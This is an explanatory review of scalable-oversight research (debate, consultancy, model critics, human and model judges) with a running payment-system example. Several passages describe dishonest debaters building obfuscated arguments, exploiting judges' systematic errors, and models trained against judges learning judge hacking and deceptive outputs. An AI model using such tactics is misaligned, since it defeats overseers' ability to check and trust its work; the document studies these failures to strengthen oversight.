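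Finally, the judge has to be right about the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. The dispute narrows to whether three statements imply a fourth, that a certain "free functor" is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors could still check the logic, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on that judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

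### Reading a bit and making a judgment

Of the 23 bits the judge reads, 20 are an address and require no judgment. The other three are values that a program could compare with a table, so this example doesn't need a person.

Human judgment is needed where no rule settles a step, for example when the question is whether the wording on the refund page would mislead customers. A person may need an afternoon to reach an answer that takes only one bit to write down. Theorists usually represent such questions as calls to an oracle, a source that the computation can consult and whose answers are treated as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how these calls would change their count.

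*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for people making mistakes when they check a claim. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but a mistake in that check could also cause a true claim to be rejected. Suppose a reviewer performs each check correctly 95% of the time and rejects the claim at the first failure. If every mistake counts against the claim, a true claim that needs ten checks has only about a 60% chance of being accepted.

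Splitting up the work can still help if the pieces are much easier than the whole. In an example about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), with assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks met the required error rates, but redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. By this reasoning, the single check at the end of cross-examination is a good use of a person's effort if that check is easy.

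### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried out debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose the defender claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but nobody has a practical way to find the factors. The defender divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and makes ten subclaims, each that one range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one subclaim must be false, but neither knows which. A challenger that guesses will usually pick a true subclaim and lose. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem because an all-powerful challenger would factor the number.

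Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this trick, because the honest side's quick test has a much simpler proof. They worried more about their physics debates, because a simple recipe let them build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim the same way. After enough repetitions, it either is defending something true or has collected many false claims that the debate has let it assume.

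Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two, and less than half of each took around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favor the honest side. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

One way around the problem is to make the defender write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so that it can't rely on subclaims that nobody can resolve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that require this, in which the honest debater can expect the larger payoff even with a limited computing budget. For the payment system, the defender would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to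 answer any plausible criticism in advance. That documentation could be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be short in the model's own form but too long for the model to produce in a form that people can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the challenger be unsure. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the challenger, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until what remains is small enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if the estimate is wrong in the direction it named and loses if the estimate is wrong in the other direction, with larger gains or losses for larger errors.

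In the factoring example, the estimator knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but has no reason to suspect any one of them, so it gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover says one of these estimates is too low and, to keep the example to one round, suppose a judge can check that range. The prover gains 0.1 if the range contains no factor, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it does. On average the prover gains nothing, so the estimator has defeated a bad argument without finding the flaw. The prover could do better only by knowing more than the estimator about where the factor is.

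But an estimator could attack a good argument in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore protects only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ is better. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 1,000, so a doubt of one in a thousand about each step is enough to discredit the whole proof.

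For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest thorough testing, so that the case for a change doesn't rest on any single test. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, it loses and the protocol produces a false alarm, which they consider the safer mistake.

Their guarantee has two weaknesses. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the right answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find such an estimator another way. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists guarantees about exploration as a requirement separate from the protocol.

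The result concerns average rewards over many questions. An average is useful for training a model, but it gives no assurance about a single system, such as a payment system that a shop is deciding whether to release. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later corrected it. When AISI wrote its research agenda, nobody had tested the protocol in practice.

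### Judges with predictable mistakes

All these protocols depend on the final judge being right. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because they average out over many debates, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn to steer the debate toward them.

Suppose the engineer who judges the shop's debates is right about 99% of ordinary questions but always gets confused by time zones. A dishonest defender would benefit from turning every dispute into one about timestamps, and the engineer could be wrong in nearly all of them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed in theory that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this kind of judge hacking as the default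 outcome of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters.

AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a safeguard in which the challenger may pick a small share of questions, say 1%, and overwrite the judge's answers to them. If the defender can still win, its argument would hold up even if the judge really were wrong about any 1% of questions, so nobody has to know where the judge's mistakes are.

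Somebody still has to know how common the judge's errors are, and an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions is very different from 1% on the questions that trained debaters would raise. Commenters on the proposal raised two further problems. Without an answer key, experiments can't directly measure how often judges are wrong, although larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison. The questions that bear on any one dispute may also be such a tiny share of all questions that the challenger could overwrite the answers to all of them, and then true claims would lose too.

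Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries whose members differ from one another. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Juries of models are often close to the second case. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of one model and gave most members the same false belief. Majority votes preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

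Discussion among the judges helped only when the panel was mixed. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members differed. Panels of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, though that drop could be chance. The mixed panels combined different models with different assigned personas, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

The debaters in these trials argued for assigned positions and had not been trained to exploit the judges. A debater with such training would be a harder test, especially for juries that weight each vote by the voter's confidence. That was the most accurate jury design Carro and colleagues tried with people, but it would backfire against a debater that had learned which mistakes people make confidently.

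## Do human judges catch more wrong answers when models argue the case?

Debate works only if the judge recognizes a flaw when someone points it out, and experiments can measure how often people do. The judge usually reads arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, then chooses between them. Researchers compare the results with those from consultancy, in which the judge has only one adviser.

### Judges who could not read the story

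Early experimenters asked hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. They gave the debaters an advantage over the judge by letting only them read the story, so the judge had to rely on the debaters' arguments and quotations.

In the earliest of these tests, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried one-turn and then two-turn debates, and neither made judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues.

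Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with debates in which the judge could ask questions. Judges were right after 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured key evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

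The debaters in that comparison were members of New York University's debate team. When a language model argued instead, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues still expect debate to help as models get better at arguing for false answers, because an opponent can point out the lies.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a large gain in accuracy when models did the debating. People who read the debates chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who didn't. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often and the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

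The judges in these experiments couldn't open the story, so they started with very little information. Debate gave them quotations from it, but many other ways of delivering those quotations might have helped too. The engineer reviewing the shop's payment system, by contrast, can open any of the 300 files but lacks the time, and perhaps the knowledge, to make sense of them all. Still, hiding the text can't fully explain the results, because the judges in the failed 2022 experiments hadn't read the full stories either.

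### Judges who already had an opinion

Overseers often have views about what they are judging, whereas people rarely have a view about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing sources the researchers had supplied. The judge could question both copies over three rounds.

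The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views did worst in consultancy, where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% in debate. Skeptics improved under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps people with mainstream views most, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant once they accounted for each person judging several claims.

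Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and each participant read only one debate or consultancy. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued without any hidden text to quote. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for research and then decided the technology wasn't viable. When one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, the other replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't work yet. Anyone who had heard of Concorde could tell that the second debater was making things up.

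| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |

After a debate, 19 people had changed a wrong answer to a right one and 4 had done the reverse. After a consultancy, 16 had improved and 18 had got worse, yet confidence rose more than in any other row of the table. An overseer who judged the protocols by how sure people felt would therefore have preferred consultancy.

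The results in the table call for caution because the people who read debates started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and so had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The groups are also small enough that the difference between their final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could be due to chance. But the gap is similar to those in the other experiments. Debate finished ahead of consultancy by ten points in the story experiment with human debaters, ten on COVID-19 claims and nine here, with different judges and subjects each time.

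The last row of the table shows a test of whether people learn something general from a debate. After reading about supersonic policy, for example, they might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because these people scored about as well as those who answered the question under debate. But their score of 58.4% was not significantly better than chance. The true difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment does not establish whether the benefit carries over.

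Prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Some participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They picked the right specific statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterward, which was still worse than guessing.

### Consultants that argue falsely half the time

Researchers measured debate's ten-point lead against a consultant they forced to argue for the wrong answer in half of all cases. A judge who always trusted this consultant would score 50%, but the same judge would score 75% if the consultant chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time.

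The results from Rahman and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. The table gives the share of judges who finished with the right answer after a consultancy:

| | Consultant argued for the truth | Consultant argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the consultant at first | 89.6% | 18.9% |
| Judge disagreed at first | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| All judges | about 84% | about 37% |

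If the consultant had argued for the truth in 70% of sessions instead of half, and judges had reacted in the same way, they would have scored about 70%, the same as after debate. If the consultant had been right more often than that, judges would have scored higher than after debate. This calculation is rough because judges might react differently to a consultant that they know chose its own side, and Rahman and colleagues didn't test one.

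Researchers have good reasons for assigning the answers: a consultant that argues for a falsehood stands in for a deceptive model, and an even split provides as many wrong answers to study as right ones. The comparison is reasonable for an overseer who suspects deception but doesn't know how often it occurs. Most people who ask a model for help are closer to open consultancy, because the model tells them the answer it thinks is best and is usually right.

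### Talking to a model that chose its own answer

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, as their first trial of sandwiching. Participants talked with an unreliable model and then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and others were about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full. On both types, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

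Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted whatever the model told them. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right 65% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person guessed on the rest, they would score 47.5%. If they instead copied the model on the rest, they would score 75.5% and beat the model without evaluating any of its arguments.

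That advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model were right on 95% of questions, the same strategy would score 96.5%. Once the model knew everything the person knew, the person would add nothing.

In the transcripts, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. When the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues add in the 2026 version of the paper that people in the original experiment were most accurate when they sent no messages at all. These figures fit the simple strategy but don't prove it, since people also ask more questions when a problem is hard. The explanation also fails for the stories, where conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Participants could hardly have known those answers beforehand, yet they still beat the model,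 so the conversation may have helped on that task.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after talking with GPT-3.5, which had originally answered exactly three of the four correctly. The instructions included tactics that Bowman and colleagues had recommended, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

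The participants improved from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Those answers were wrong 192 times, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases. Their overall score implies that they also answered incorrectly about 100 times when the model's original answer was right.

The 72 successes are mixed evidence of people's skill as judges. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions would help little against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

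### How checking can make people more wrong

Perhaps those participants needed more time and a way to check facts. In a larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and defended, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The model also gave half of the freelancers a list of research questions, but the list did not improve their accuracy.

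The two groups scored 73% and 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it, even though together they spent about 1,700 hours on research.

Participants reported how likely they thought each answer was to be correct before seeing GPT-4's choice, after reading it, and after their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. An answer usually contains several claims, and many of them are true even when the conclusion is false. A person who checks some of these claims and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, although those claims don't support it. Later participants also grew more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct one.

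Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests that seeing the answer first pulled both good and bad researchers toward the model's score. If so, a reviewer who might catch the model's errors is more useful if they do their own research before reading its answer.

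In practice, overseers usually know what the model claims. The engineer who reviews the payment system knows that the agent has reported it finished. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect and point out that it could also bias a debate judge who knows or can guess which side the model under review favors. Michael and colleagues did not test this, because their judges had no strong opinions to begin with.

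### Has any protocol beaten open consultancy?

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. The experiments by Michael, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues can't show whether one would, because their consultants argued for assigned answers rather than choosing their own.

The experiment with 192 people comes closest to a direct test. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which amounts to a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, while those who only talked to the model scored 69%. But the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Longer debates might do better. Recchia has since studied debate with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable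 oversight strategy* (2026).

These models should also have been easy to beat as consultants. According to Recchia and colleagues, Roger (2024), who coined the term "open consultancy", had in mind a model trained to convince an evaluator of its chosen answer. Such training would reward persuasion whether or not the answer was right. A protocol that only matches an untrained consultant may still be useful if it holds up better when models are trained to persuade, but someone would have to show that with human judges.

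When the model's original answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight, participants who had read arguments for both answers were right more often than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern with model judges.

Overall accuracy can hide an improvement in catching wrong answers. If a model gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, a judge who accepts them all is 95% accurate but catches no errors. A protocol that catches half the errors but also rejects 4% of the right answers scores lower, at 93.7%. It raises 38 false alarms to catch 25 errors, which a shop might gladly accept if each of those errors could send customers' money to the wrong place.

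### Juries of people

Combining the votes of several judges is another way to make up for the weaknesses of a single judge. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

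Most of that improvement comes from the debate. About 60% of individual judgments were right after the debate, and if three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right 65% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence also added very little, giving the right verdict in 47 groups compared with 45 for a simple majority.

Discussion did not help. In another part of the study, people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed the debate with two models, each arguing for one side, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A company with three reviewers would do just as well collecting their verdicts separately.

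Judges' confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. After a debate, 75% of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments. But only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence, so somebody would have to settle the rest another way. Accepting high-confidence verdicts would be risky after a consultancy, which raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

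### Model judges given the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight models as well. The table compares six of them with people:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
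| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. One likely reason the models' results differed from people's is that most of the models already knew the facts. A person could learn from a debate that Concorde existed, but a model that had read about Concorde many times would learn little. Gemma, a very small model, became much less accurate after reading arguments that it may have been too weak to evaluate.

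To imitate people with mistaken views, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate had raised the accuracy of people with false beliefs from 20% to 44%, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Unlike people who are actually mistaken, the models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, and they may simply have been following that instruction. They were also told to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

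The models also changed their answers when other models disagreed with them. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. When the copies had to agree on a verdict, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Rahman and colleagues found a smaller difference between people and models. After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time and people did so 70.1% of the time. Models can therefore be a fair substitute for human judges on some questions, but a developer who chose a protocol using only Claude Sonnet 4's results would have rejected debate on the questions where it helped people.

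## When does a model critic help whoever gives the verdict?

In a debate, the judge weighs the arguments of two advocates, while critique gives the judge only the objections. Critique relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. The double refund, for example, was easy to confirm once someone had pointed to the two settings that caused it.

### Critics for human reviewers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to write critiques of such summaries. In one example, a narrator praises a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the story is set in a video game, which a reader can confirm from the words "Minecraft Steve".

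People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the intended flaws 50% more often. For every 100 flaws that unaided people reported, assisted people reported about 150, about 100 of them taken directly from the model's critiques. The critiques helped people find more flaws, but they also seem to have replaced some of people's own searching.

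Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can be better at telling whether an answer is flawed than at saying what the flaw is, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This matters because a judge can check a specific flaw but has to take a warning that doesn't identify one on trust.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, using planted bugs both to train the critic and to test it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI instructed contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries, and then to rank several critiques of the altered code. It trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would rate highly.

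Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the model. They attribute the gap mainly to people writing fewer comments, and then to their not knowing particular libraries.

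Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without it. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added them, so their main contribution was judgment. This supports letting a model search while a person decides. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people could have supplied better hypotheses, since prefilled comments may discourage them from looking elsewhere.

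CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique gave the answer a much lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may come from reviewers believing critiques that were wrong.

### Finding more flaws and inventing more

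A critic that makes more claims will usually catch more real flaws and also invent more. OpenAI controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total of

quality score + (length bonus × number of passages criticized)

Suppose a critique with two comments has a quality score of 1.0 and one with six comments scores 0.4. A length bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the short one ahead, 1.2 to 1.0, but a bonus of 0.2 puts the long one ahead, 1.6 to 1.4. OpenAI could therefore make CriticGPT more or less cautious by changing the bonus, without retraining the model, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help reviewers most. Teams of people and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT could alone at any setting, because people could delete an invented bug without losing the real ones.

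False alarms do more harm when real faults are rare. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on short functions. If 10% of the functions were faulty, 34.7% or 59.2% of the rejections would be of correct code, depending on which of two sets of labels one accepts. If 30% were faulty, those figures would drop to 12.1% and 27.3%.

The lower figures imply that the reviewer was about 6% as likely to reject a correct function as a faulty one. If only one function in a hundred were faulty, as might be true of a mature codebase, about 85% of its rejections would still be wrong. These figures come from a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Asking for the verdict alone produced fewer false alarms, but it would leave an engineer with no explanation or fix to check.

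*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found the same weakness in models reviewing circuit designs. They rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking the models for their reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change.

Somebody has to deal with all these reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Adding more critics may not help, because models often share errors. In the paper's trials, more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to attack such claims. A practical test exposed the error that adversarial argument had missed.

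Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. At OpenAI, engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For the shop, the most useful report of a double refund would include a test that triggers one, so the engineer could run the test instead of judging how convincing the critic was.

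### When a critic helps a weaker model

Researchers have studied critics mostly with model judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and a judge answering alone on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant had to argue for an assigned answer. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

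In some trials, the models chose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only a consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, the judge accepted wrong choices much less often but rejected slightly more right ones.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critic improves a judge's verdicts, using judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. They scored the judges in a way that prevents one from doing well by accepting everything. For right answers and for wrong answers separately, they combined precision (the share of answers the judge put in that group that belong there) with recall (the share of answers belonging there that the judge put in it):

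F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 70% accurate but has an F1 of 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The comparison was with open consultancy, which has no critic. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself on the way to a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts:

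| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
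| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not. Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge working alone did better with that prompt.

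Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to be useful. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the critic's model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that is not enough. Second, the judge must verify the critique rather than accept and summarize it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which a critic helped the judge. The problem asked for a tree (a branching network) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out only totals smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three nodes, for instance, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size at least 1, so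 a total of 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

In the other example, a critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program had no such case. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, even though running the program once would have confirmed it.

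Five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions, because both held in the three pairings that gained and neither held in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. A separate judge is worth having when the critic might mislead, but these critics were free to agree or disagree, and Elasky and colleagues had not trained them to win.

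### One critique or a longer exchange

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening arguments agreed with judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on programming problems, so the gain did not come merely from reading more text. For a single review, one independent critique may be enough.

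Longer exchanges can help when a model is optimized more strongly to satisfy the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by generating 50 answers to each question and favoring those that the judge scored highest. On programming problems, this made the answers less accurate because the judge preferred convincing errors. Adding a critic countered the effect. A rebuttal from the model that proposed the answer raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Choosing the critiques that most damaged the proposer brought no significant extra gain. The main results cover only 28 questions. The debaters also could not reason privately before they wrote, so some critics raised several false objections before reaching a real one.

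### Training a model against its judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model attempts tasks, a judge model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model can practice against the same judge thousands of times, so it has many opportunities for judge hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems with judges that could not see the correct answers. One judge accepted 57% of a model's answers at the start of training and 91% by the end, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even this judge accepted another model's fluent solution, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

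The danger that a model will fool its judge is greatest on tasks the model often gets wrong. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an upper bound of 1 − accuracy on the gap between approval and accuracy. The gap can reach only 5 percentage points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but 67 points for one that is right 33% of the time.

Having a judge reason before it decides is not enough to prevent deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against such judges learned to earn high scores from a stronger reference judge by writing deceptive outputs. These outputs also scored well on a common benchmark.

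A model critic might help a judge more when it faces an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants, who argue unopposed, to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on a larger scale in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the two roles split the reward. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

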